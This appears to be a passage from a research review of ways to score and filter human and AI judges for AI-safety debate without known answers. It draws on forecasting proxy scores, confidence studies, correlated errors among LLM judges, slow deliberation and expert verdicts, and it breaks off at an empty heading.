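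To calculate agreement, Kurvers and colleagues had to turn each forecast into a yes or a no, which treats 51% and 99% alike. Proxy scoring keeps the probabilities and is based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is 2(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A proxy score replaces the outcome y with the crowd's forecast c, giving 2(p − c)². Lower is better for both scores.

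Suppose the crowd puts the chance of a ceasefire by June at 80%. A forecaster who says 70% gets a proxy score of 2 × (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.02, and one who says 30% gets 2 × (0.3 − 0.8)² = 0.50. Both scores are available the same day. The Brier scores can't be calculated until June, when they will be 0.18 and 0.98 if there is a ceasefire, or 0.98 and 0.18 if there isn't. If 80% is the true probability, the expected Brier scores are 0.34 and 0.82, which differ by 0.48, the same as the proxy scores.

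The example also shows how comparing forecasters with a crowd can measure their skill better than comparing them with the outcome. Even if the crowd is exactly right, there is no ceasefire one time in five, and the worse forecaster then scores better against the outcome. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* presents evidence from a simulation and a study of 894 people, in which comparison with peers measured forecasting skill more efficiently than comparison with outcomes. This advantage probably wouldn't carry over to debate, because most debate questions, unlike forecasting questions, already have a right answer that chance can't change, even if nobody knows it.

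Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared proxy scores with many other ways of finding good forecasters. They reviewed earlier studies and analysed 515 people from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that Irving and Askell took as their model. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and correlated the scores from one half with accuracy on the other. The table omits the signs of the correlations, so a higher number means a better predictor of accuracy.

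| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Past accuracy, first forecasts only | 0.62 |
| Proxy score | 0.60 |
| Proxy score, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Making small rather than large revisions | 0.45 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Proxy scores predicted accuracy better than any other measure Atanasov and Himmelstein could calculate without knowing the outcomes. They did more than twice as well as intelligence tests, while self-rated expertise and advanced degrees were useless as predictors. Forecasters could revise their answers as news came in, so someone who followed the news closely would stay near both the crowd and the eventual outcome. A judge who reads a debate once can't do this, so the figures for first forecasts are more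 relevant to judging.

The split into random halves probably overstates how well every predictor based on the forecasts works, because both halves cover the same period. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed earlier work in which forecasters' accuracy rankings correlated at only 0.37 and 0.44 from one tournament season to the next. The crowd forecast was also more refined than a simple average, since it used recent forecasts, gave more weight to people who updated often, and moved the result further from 50%.

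Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, removed the differences in timing by asking everyone to forecast the same events at the same moments. Their main analysis covered 175 online workers who made five rounds of forecasts, three weeks apart, about 11 events in politics, economics and the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein's review, proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with accuracy on the same questions. Himmelstein and colleagues also split the 11 questions into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. On average, proxy scores on one group correlated at 0.44 with accuracy on the other.

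That is lower than the 0.60 in the larger dataset, but five or six questions are too few to measure anyone well. In a talk about the experiment, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) reported that past accuracy on so few questions predicted later accuracy only slightly better than proxy scores did.

They also used the scores as a filter, picking the forecasters with the best proxy scores so far in each round and comparing them with random groups. A single forecaster chosen this way was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. Selection worked by removing people who made large errors, but it did not make the full crowd more accurate. It also separated poor forecasters from average ones better than it separated good ones from excellent ones. A similar filter for debate judges might therefore be good at rejecting the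 worst candidates but much less good at finding the "superjudges" that Irving and Askell hoped for.

Tests with known answers may be as useful as peer scores where developers can write suitable questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. The test measures specialised skills, such as attention to how common an event is, and some of these predict accuracy even after accounting for general intelligence. Nobody appears to have built an equivalent test for debate judges.

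### When the most confident person is wrong

Stated confidence is another score that needs no answer key, so one could keep the judges or verdicts with the highest confidence. But Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that people's confidence follows what most others think rather than what is true.

Koriat paired people who never met and, for each question, took the answer of whichever member was more confident. In a visual task where most people chose correctly, this rule was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Koriat then asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and deliberately included many questions that most people get wrong.

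| Whose answer | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Better member overall | 82.5% | 26.6% |

When most people were wrong, it was better to take the answer of the less confident member of a pair, which was right 31.9% of the time. In Koriat's example, if two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

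Compared with following the better member, following the more confident member gained 3.4 points on questions where the majority was right and lost 6.7 points where the majority was wrong. On these figures, following the more confident member is better overall only if the majority is wrong on fewer than about a third of the questions. Carro and colleagues got more accurate verdicts by keeping only the confident ones. That fits this pattern, because the people in their experiment were right more often than not after the debate.

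Koriat proposes that people answer a question by sampling considerations from a pool they largely share with others. If most of the considerations they sample favor one answer, they feel confident in it, and other people drawing on the same pool will probably choose it too. In a debate, the debaters supply much of that pool, so a persuasive false argument could make judges both wrong and confident.

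A developer therefore shouldn't treat confidence as an independent check on agreement, because a judge's confidence and agreement with the majority may measure the same thing. However, Koriat's result is about individual answers. It provides little evidence about people who are habitually confident, because Koriat removed those habitual differences before comparing the members of a pair.

Koriat also asked some people the same questions twice, a week apart. Taking the more confident of one person's two answers helped less than taking the more confident of two people's answers, because one person's answers correlated at 0.63, compared with 0.02 for two different people. Asking an AI judge the same question several times has the same drawback, and asking several different AI judges also has it to a surprising degree.

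### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Developers often combine verdicts from several language models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In two of the four datasets, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. In all three, the right answer is the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two AI responses, and the answer key is fixed.

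Kohli marked each verdict right or wrong and calculated how strongly each pair of models' errors correlated. The correlation is 0 if one model's mistakes make the other's no more likely, and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same items. On the main dataset, the average over all 36 pairs was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

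By this formula, even an unlimited number of equally similar models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

Kohli then simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if each model kept its own error rates but made its mistakes independently of the others'. The "weighted vote" below uses Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's error rates without needing known answers.

| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Majority vote if independent |
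|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main dataset) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Of the methods in the experiment, the weighted vote comes closest to filtering judges without knowing the right answers, and it was no better than an ordinary majority on three of the four datasets. A good filter could have helped on SNLI, where the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat the majority by 6.5 points, but identifying that judge required the answer key. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy added only 0.2 points on the main dataset and nothing on the other three, so the judges' shared errors are a bigger problem than the difficulty of estimating who is accurate.

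Even unanimous verdicts were sometimes wrong. All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, and 9% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the models' errors were independent. Every model was wrong on 51 items, though with three possible answers they did not always choose the same wrong one. In a debate with only two answers, they would all have chosen the same wrong answer, and any judge who chose the right one would have lost marks for disagreeing with them.

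Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, because models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than models from different ones. The three most similar pairs were all made up of models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

Part of this similarity may come from how Kohli defined errors. When the 100 annotators were divided, a model that disagreed with their majority wasn't clearly wrong, and the nine models could have shared a reasonable reading that most annotators rejected. Kohli adjusted for difficulty by grouping items by how much the annotators disagreed, but this explained only 7% of the gap between actual majorities and those of independent judges on the main dataset. The adjustment misses items that are easy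 for people but hard for language models. Annotator disagreement is less of a concern on RewardBench, where the answers don't come from an annotator vote and the average error correlation was still 0.44. Kohli also estimates that panels of human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panels, although the humans had an advantage because their votes set the answer key.

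Asking one model the same question several times works even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) collected several verdicts from each judge on each item, with some randomness in the outputs. Errors in repeated verdicts had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors had been independent.

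Better judges leave fewer errors for voting to correct. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models that compared students' solutions with a reference answer. Three-model juries drawn from the five best judges added only 0.06 points to an accuracy of about 89%.

Some of the agreement between AI judges has nothing to do with the content they are judging. All nine of Kohli's models favoured whichever response came first on RewardBench, despite instructions not to. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two responses changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 15% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge. Judges that favour the same position will agree more often, so this shared bias raises their agreement scores.

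In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges agreed more when they had less information. Six AI judges assessed how well AI agents had used software tools. Pairs of judges agreed on 79.1% of verdicts when they had a reference answer and 92.6% when they didn't. Agreement rose because the prompt led them to use a narrower range of verdicts, not because they had reached a genuine consensus. Without a reference answer, judges of similar size also agreed more with each other, a pattern that disappeared when they had one. A large, more capable judge could therefore get a low agreement score in a pool made up mostly of small models.

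### Ranking AI judges without an answer key

The most direct attempt to score AI judges without known answers comes from Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. Their judges compare responses from pairs of language models, and the method estimates the quality of each model and the reliability of each judge together. It assumes that judge k prefers model i to model j with probability

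1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two models' qualities and γₖ measures how sharply the judge responds to differences between them. If one model is better by one unit, a judge with γ = 3.5 prefers it 97% of the time. A judge with γ = 0.05 prefers it 51% of the time, which is close to tossing a coin.

In one test, Xu and colleagues assembled eight judges, two of which they had identified beforehand as high-quality. The method scored those two highest, at 3.5 and 2.9, and the worst judge below 0.05. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because one of the six supposedly weaker judges scored 2.8, almost as high as the second chosen judge. Both chosen judges also come from the same company, Moonshot AI, so similar tastes could have raised both their scores. The method assumes that judges' errors are independent, and Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work.

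They also compared the results with human preferences. Ten AI judges' ranking of 20 chatbots correlated at 0.996 with one based on human votes when the method weighted the judges, and at 0.970 when all judges counted equally. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, matching general opinion at the time. So the weights probably favoured more useful judges, at least for predicting what people like. Xu and colleagues caution that γ measures how well a judge separates models along the ranking the method has learned, not objective correctness. If most judges reward confident writing, a judge who does so consistently will get a high γ.

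*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that some facts about the quality of the models being compared can't be determined without known answers, however one combines the judges' scores. This holds even if everyone agrees on what the rating scale means.

A judge can also look good or bad depending on which people it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge's ratings of 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The judge's ratings correlated at between 0.43 and 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the AI judge did. Both groups would have passed statistical checks for noise, and a developer who used the crowdworkers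 as the reference would have rejected the judge.

### Questions without a persuasive opponent

In Kurvers and colleagues' datasets, people looked at mammograms or guessed city sizes without anyone arguing for the wrong answer. Some cases misled most of them, but only because those cases happened to be difficult. Koriat's experiment is closer to debate because it deliberately included misleading lines and shapes, and people's more confident answers about these were more likely to be wrong. However, nobody adjusted the lines and shapes in response to people's answers.

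Forecasters could read different newspapers and bring different knowledge to the same question, so some of their errors were independent. Debate judges all read the same transcript, and they might agree because a skilled honest debater convinced them of the truth or because a skilled dishonest one convinced them of a mistake. The correlations between agreement and accuracy found in forecasting and medicine may therefore be higher or lower than those in debate.

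Yang and colleagues tested judges on an ordinary set of comparisons, PandaLM, and an adversarial one, LLMBar. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 77.9% of the time on PandaLM but only 46.3% on LLMBar, no better than guessing. A pool of such judges would be accurate enough for agreement scores to work on the ordinary questions but not on the adversarial ones.

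## Experiments on thinking time: slower judges as the standard

If most judges accept a misleading argument, comparing judges with each other rewards the ones who accepted it. Irving and Askell also suggested comparing judges with people who had more time to think. They expected people's direct answers to reflect mostly fast, intuitive judgement, and wanted AI systems to learn from slow deliberation as well. Their ideal standard was the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time and no biases. A judge who spends an hour on a debate instead of five minutes comes only slightly closer to that ideal.

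As a filter, the idea would work like this:

1. Draw a sample of debates, say 50, from those that need judging.
2. Have a few extra-thinking judges decide each one, and take their majority as the reference verdict.
3. Have every candidate judge the same debates at the normal pace, without seeing the reference verdicts.
4. Keep the candidates whose quick verdicts match the reference most often, and let them judge the remaining debates at the normal pace.

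These steps don't require a known answer, but they work only if extra time removes errors. Extra time might do nothing if the judge lacks something that thinking can't supply, or it might entrench an error if the judge spends it finding reasons for a first impression. Nobody appears to have run the whole procedure on debates, but many experiments have tested how extra time affects people's judgements.

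### How much better the slow judges must be

In the earlier example of a shared error, the independent and conforming judges were equally accurate on ordinary debates. On the fifth of debates that were misleading, the independent judge was right 70% of the time, the conforming judge 20% and the pool 30%. The conforming judge still scored higher on agreement with the pool.

Now suppose the reference comes from a judge given extra thinking time, who is right on 95% of ordinary debates. The table shows how often each candidate would match this judge, depending on how much the extra time helps with misleading debates. It assumes that, within each type of debate, the candidate and this judge make mistakes independently.

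| Slow judge's accuracy on misleading debates | Independent judge's match rate | Conforming judge's match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (time does nothing) | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| 45% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| 90% | 74.8% | 66.8% |

The filter ranks the better candidate higher only if slow judges are right on more than 50% of the debates that fool other judges, so higher average accuracy is not enough. If extra time raises accuracy on these debates from 30% to 45%, the slow judge is clearly better than the quick ones, but the filter still ranks the worse candidate higher.

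### Forty-five seconds or an hour: the QuALITY questions

The clearest case of extra time turning a wrong majority into a right one comes from a reading test. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. Five online workers read each question and its four options, searched the text for 40 seconds and then had five more seconds to answer. Other workers read the whole text at their own pace and answered 20 questions about it, which took them 50 to 60 minutes. Half of the 6,737 questions counted as hard, meaning that most of the quick readers got them wrong and the untimed readers got them right.

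Pang and colleagues then gave 367 of the questions to new untimed readers, three for each question. The majority answer matched the official one on 93.5% of the questions, and on 89.1% of the hard ones. Both figures are far above the 50% mark, so a filter that used untimed readers as its reference should favour the quick readers who resist the common mistake.

However, the official answers came from a majority vote of earlier untimed readers and the question's writer. The 89.1% therefore measures agreement between two groups of slow readers, which isn't quite the same as being right. The earlier readers also earned bonuses for matching the majority, and Pang and colleagues removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 75% in any round, which in effect filtered the slow readers by agreement.

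The debates that Michael and colleagues later ran on some of these stories provide a more independent check. They used only hard questions on which every untimed reader had chosen the official answer, and asked the debaters, who had read the stories, whether that answer was correct. The debaters rated it ambiguous 10% of the time and probably or definitely wrong 3% of the time, so even a unanimous verdict from slow readers was open to doubt about one time in eight. Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that the best achievable accuracy was about 92.5%.

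The QuALITY results probably also overstate how much extra time would help a debate judge. The quick readers failed largely because they had only 40 seconds to read thousands of words, so extra time gave the slow readers more evidence. Debate judges can normally read the whole transcript at the usual pace, so an extra hour would let them think longer about the same evidence, which may help much less.

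### Judging headlines quickly and slowly

Psychologists disagree about whether reflection makes people more accurate or just better at defending what they already believe. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, describe evidence for both views. People who are good with numbers are more divided along party lines over climate change and gun control, as if they used their skill to defend their side. But people who do well on tests of reflective thinking are better at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever party the headlines favour. Most of this evidence compares different people, so it doesn't show how extra time would change one person's answer.

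Bago and colleagues showed people 16 political headlines and asked whether each was accurate. One group first had to answer within seven seconds while memorising a pattern of dots, then answered again with no time limit and nothing to memorise. According to their statistical model, the odds of believing a false headline fell by about a third between the two answers, while belief in true headlines hardly changed. The improvement was the same whether or not a headline suited the person's politics.

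In this experiment, people were more willing to believe headlines that favoured their party, and extra time neither increased nor reduced this bias. If quick and slow debate judges share a political leaning, matching the quick judges' verdicts to the slow judges' would not remove it.

The first answer sometimes influenced the second. Another group answered only once, with no time limit, and distinguished true from false better than the first group did in its second answers, both on politically neutral headlines and on those that went against their party. A developer who wants unbiased reference verdicts should therefore avoid asking judges who get extra time for a quick verdict first, even though using the same people for both would be cheaper.

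Time made less difference in an experiment without the memory task. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 people to judge 32 headlines each. Accuracy was 69.6% with a six-second limit and 72.7% without one. Political leaning and familiarity with a headline influenced people under both conditions. The difference may be small partly because people without a limit didn't take much longer. In a pilot study with no limit, the median answer took 6.9 seconds. Judges given an hour to think may not use it all unless the task or the pay encourages them to.

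The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) used GPT-4 to insert false information into some live news headlines, and sent altered and unaltered headlines to 110 people's phones for two weeks. Sometimes people had only seven seconds to read a headline, but they had unlimited time to rate it. The reading limit raised the average accuracy rating of false headlines by 0.22 points on a five-point scale and left the rating of true ones about the same.

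All three experiments found that rushed people believe more falsehoods, which is encouraging for a filter meant to find judges who resist falsehoods. But extra time improved judgements only modestly, and even the slowest judgements took far less time than an extra-thinking judge would spend. People reading headlines also didn't face a skilled debater with prepared answers to their second thoughts, as a debate judge would.

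### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

The filter selects people whose quick verdicts resemble slow ones. In a closely related project, Ought, a research non-profit, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to train software to predict slow judgements. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the project to "distillation", in which developers train a fast AI system to imitate careful human thinking. The project ran into problems, which are the main reason it is instructive.

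Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people estimated quantities without looking them up, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they decided whether a political statement was true, with a search engine to help. On the estimation task, people gave a probability after 15 seconds and could revise it during the next minute and again during the three minutes after that. On the political task, the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

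Evans and colleagues held back some slow judgements for the software to predict. It could learn from other people's answers to the same question and from the same person's answers to other questions, but it usually didn't have that person's quick answer to the same question. They scored the predictions by mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the one the person gave.

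| Method | Error on estimation | Error on political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best method | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best method, with 97% of slow judgements removed from the training data | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Taking the square root of these numbers gives a typical error in percentage points. On the estimation task, the best method typically missed by 31 points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%. On political statements, it missed by 35 points, again compared with 37. The last row is more encouraging because removing nearly all the slow judgements made the predictions only a little worse. This suggests that a few slow judgements can help a lot when there are plenty of quick ones.

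Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset had serious limitations. Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People could move on early, so a "slow" judgement sometimes took less than 30 seconds. The best prediction method also used only the pool's answers to each question, regardless of who gave them.

This is a problem for a filter, which depends on differences in skill between judges. When Evans and colleagues ranked people on half of the estimation data and tested them on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two thirds were all equally accurate. But the median person had answered only five questions, far fewer than the 20 to 30 that Kurvers and colleagues needed to rank people by agreement. The result is therefore weak evidence that skill differences are small, and better evidence that a test of the filter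 needs many more verdicts per judge, and questions on which more work steadily improves the answer, as Evans and colleagues recommend.

### AI judges that reason for longer

Developers can control an AI judge's thinking time by limiting how many tokens, or pieces of text, it writes before its verdict. For example, Laddha and colleagues compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens with verdicts that could follow up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. They also told the quick judges to look only at the final answer, so the two conditions differed in more than length.

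Reasoning usually helps small models judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on RewardBench. The reasoning models generally did better, even when the others were given worked examples, a marking guide or several votes. They were also about 6% more consistent when the researchers introduced biases, such as changing the order of the responses.

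The benefit of reasoning depends on the subject. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models on three sets of comparisons. Accuracy rose most in mathematics and coding, where a judge can check each step. It rose little on questions of safety and knowledge, and sometimes fell. On the datasets with reported token use, reasoning used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens. The examples they examined suggest that reasoning does harm when a judge widens the question and brings in irrelevant considerations.

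Zhang and colleagues also trained a program to decide when a judge should reason. On questions like those in its training data, it often did better than reasoning every time, with about half the computation. The quick verdict must therefore sometimes have been right where the slow one was wrong. A filter that used an always-reasoning judge as its reference would penalise candidates for being right on those questions.

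A small amount of reasoning can also produce most of the gain. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tested an AI judge, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, on very long videos.

| Reasoning setting | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 364 | 51.7% |
| Low | 1,035 | 59.2% |
| Medium | 1,447 | 59.5% |
| High | 1,948 | 59.7% |

The judge mainly struggled to find the relevant evidence in the video, and reasoning for longer about the wrong evidence didn't solve that. In debate, the debaters are supposed to find the evidence, so this limit might matter less, but a slow judge still depends on what the debaters choose to present.

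A judge may also keep missing one kind of error even with a better prompt. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to compare doctors' notes with transcripts of the consultations. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. That fell to 50% to 63% when the note was missing a fact, and 50% is chance. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not make the judges usable for detecting missing facts.

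The judge did better when Fox and colleagues had it first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. Even so, the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with missing facts. A judge told to think for longer may adopt a procedure like this, but it may also just think more about what is already in the note. An honest debater can help by naming the missing fact, which gives both quick and slow judges something to check.

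### The cost of slow verdicts

Producing the reference verdicts may take less time than testing the candidates, because every candidate can be compared with the same verdicts. If three slow judges each spend an hour on each of 50 debates, they need 150 hours. If 1,000 candidates then spend five minutes on each debate, they need about 4,200 hours. The slow judges would account for less than 4% of the total.

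Slow verdicts can also cost less than the time they take would suggest. In Pang and colleagues' figures, an untimed answer cost about 73 cents on average, compared with about 33 cents for a quick one. The untimed answers were this cheap because a reader could answer 20 questions after reading the text once. Reference judges could save money in the same way if several debates drew on the same source. But developers would have to repeat the exercise during training, because the debaters will learn new arguments that the old sample doesn't contain.

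Slowing down every judge would be much more expensive. AISI still lists as an open question whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts alignment, since they would produce less training data. The filter avoids most of that loss because only the reference judges slow down. AISI also asks whether people can learn how much time a decision deserves, and notes that the best policy is to decide very easy and very hard questions quickly. This suggests using the slow judges' hours on debates of medium difficulty. On a debate far beyond their ability, they might do little better than guess even after an hour, and the other judges would then be measured against that guess.

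### When quick and slow judges share a false premise

Extra thinking time helps least when the judge's mistake comes from an assumption the judge never thinks to question. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between experts about whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal. The layperson judging it misunderstood the question and sided with the lying debater. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so nothing in the debate corrected it. A judge with more time to study the transcript could have misread the question the same way and reached the same verdict. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

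Judges' mistakes in the debates run by Michael and colleagues suggest that more time would help with some errors but not others. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening case, and another round might have helped. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, though the judge might have caught it on a second reading. But in 17% the judge misread the question, and in 46% the honest debater didn't present important evidence. (The percentages overlap because a debate could have several problems.) Longer reflection can't recover evidence that isn't in the transcript. It also may not settle an argument built to be too tangled to check, as OpenAI found with judges who spent an hour on a debate and still failed.

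Developers can partly check for this problem without known answers by counting how often the slow majority overturns the quick one. If it almost never does, the slow reference adds little to an ordinary agreement score, and the filter won't remove any premise the two groups share. If it often does, the extra time is changing people's minds, but developers need known answers to tell whether the new judgments are better.

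## Comparisons with experts: expert judgement as the standard

In Irving and Askell's debate about computational problems, the layperson might not have corrected their misunderstanding even with more time, but an expert in the field would probably have noticed it at once. Expert verdicts are therefore most attractive as a reference when judges make the same mistake because none of them knows the subject.

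The filter works like the one that uses slow judges, except that experts supply the reference verdicts and the candidates are lay judges. It is harder to set up because someone has to decide who counts as an expert, and debates on different subjects, such as cardiology and tax law, need different experts.

### Knowledge of the subject and skill at weighing arguments

An expert may already know the answer to a question or may work it out from the debaters' arguments. A lay judge can reach the same answer as the expert in either way. Debate needs judges who can work out the answer from the arguments, because it is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows beforehand.

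Suppose two candidates judge debates about medicine, and the experts are always right. One is a nurse who knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest, so the nurse agrees with the experts 80% of the time. The other knows no medicine but follows arguments well and agrees with the experts 75% of the time. The filter ranks the nurse higher. But in debates about contract law, the nurse can only guess and is right half the time, while the other candidate may still be right 75% of the time.

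That assumes skill at weighing arguments carries over from medicine to law. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that it could, even though expertise often fails to transfer between subjects. They also mention mixed evidence on experts as judges. Knowing a subject seems to reduce bias, but expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

Developers could make the filter depend less on knowledge by asking candidates for their answer before each debate and scoring only the debates where they had no idea what the answer was. They could also draw the sample from several subjects, so that few people could do well through knowledge alone.

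The standard also depends on whether experts are told to use everything they know or only the transcript. Experts who use everything they know are more likely to be right, but the transcript may not support their verdicts. For instance, an expert might remember evidence that the honest debater left out, and a careful lay judge who relied on the transcript would then be marked wrong for disagreeing. Experts limited to the transcript would be a fairer standard for judging how well lay judges weigh arguments, but they would be wrong more often. Nobody appears to have compared the two instructions.

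### How accurate experts are

The best-known evidence against political experts comes from Philip Tetlock, who ran a series of small forecasting tournaments between 1984 and 2003 in which 284 officials, professors, journalists and other experts made 28,000 predictions. According to Tetlock's summary, *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* (University of Pennsylvania), the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually lost to simple formulas that extrapolated from the past. Those most prominent in the media tended to do worse than the less famous ones. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock says in an interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

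*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, explains that "chance" here means a forecast that gives each of three possible outcomes a probability of one third. The experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, spread their confidence over the same three outcomes and barely beat that forecast. Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than the experts, which popular accounts of the book tend to leave out. The experts were no better in their own field than outside it.

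This was a hard test. Collins repeats the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were difficult and the three options left out the foolish answers that experts would have known to avoid. The experts probably also answered many questions off the top of their heads. A debate judge also doesn't have to predict the future, which may be what political experts do worst. Tetlock thinks they are good at posing questions and imagining possibilities, which might make them better debaters than judges.

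*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested experts on facts instead of forecasts. In six workshops, 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity described their backgrounds to each other, then rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions from their field. People's self-ratings correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, so participants largely agreed about who the best experts were.

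Colleagues' ratings were poor at predicting which experts would come closest to the truth. Burgman and colleagues correlated each person's status, meaning their average rating from colleagues, with the size of their errors. A negative correlation means that higher-status experts tended to make smaller errors. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 for first answers and from −0.47 to 0.12 after a discussion. None was statistically significant, but the six workshops were small, with 13 to 25 people answering five to ten questions each. After the discussion, the correlation was negative in five of the six workshops, although practically zero in one of those, so status may have some predictive value. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate experts is to test them.

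*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) tested how well academics could forecast the results of an experiment. Online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under different incentives, such as a bonus or a comparison with other workers. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 economists and psychologists the results for three incentives and asked them to predict the results for 15 more. The average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the real results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An academic's rank, citations, field and experience with the topic made no difference to accuracy, just as advanced degrees had failed to predict accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

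Students and online workers made larger errors than the academics, mainly because they misjudged how much people would press the keys overall. But they were as good as the academics at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. The online workers' average ranking correlated more strongly with the real one (0.95) than the academics' average ranking did (0.83). Ranking matters for debate because a judge also has to say which of two answers is better.

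Accuracy on one incentive helped predict accuracy on the others, especially among non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope used such results, along with measures of effort and confidence, to identify the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who outperformed the academics by 15%. They caution that experts might do better on questions that involve institutional detail, such as health insurance, or with more than a few minutes to answer.

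Experts also do better when they find out quickly whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues cite weather forecasters, who improve with experience because they can check their forecasts against the next day's weather. Debate is meant for questions where judges get no such feedback. A developer would therefore do better to choose experts by a test with known answers than by reputation, and to use the majority verdict of several experts instead of one. This loses some of the appeal of a filter that needs no known answers, but far fewer people have to take the test than if developers tested every lay judge.

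### Finding experts by their consistency

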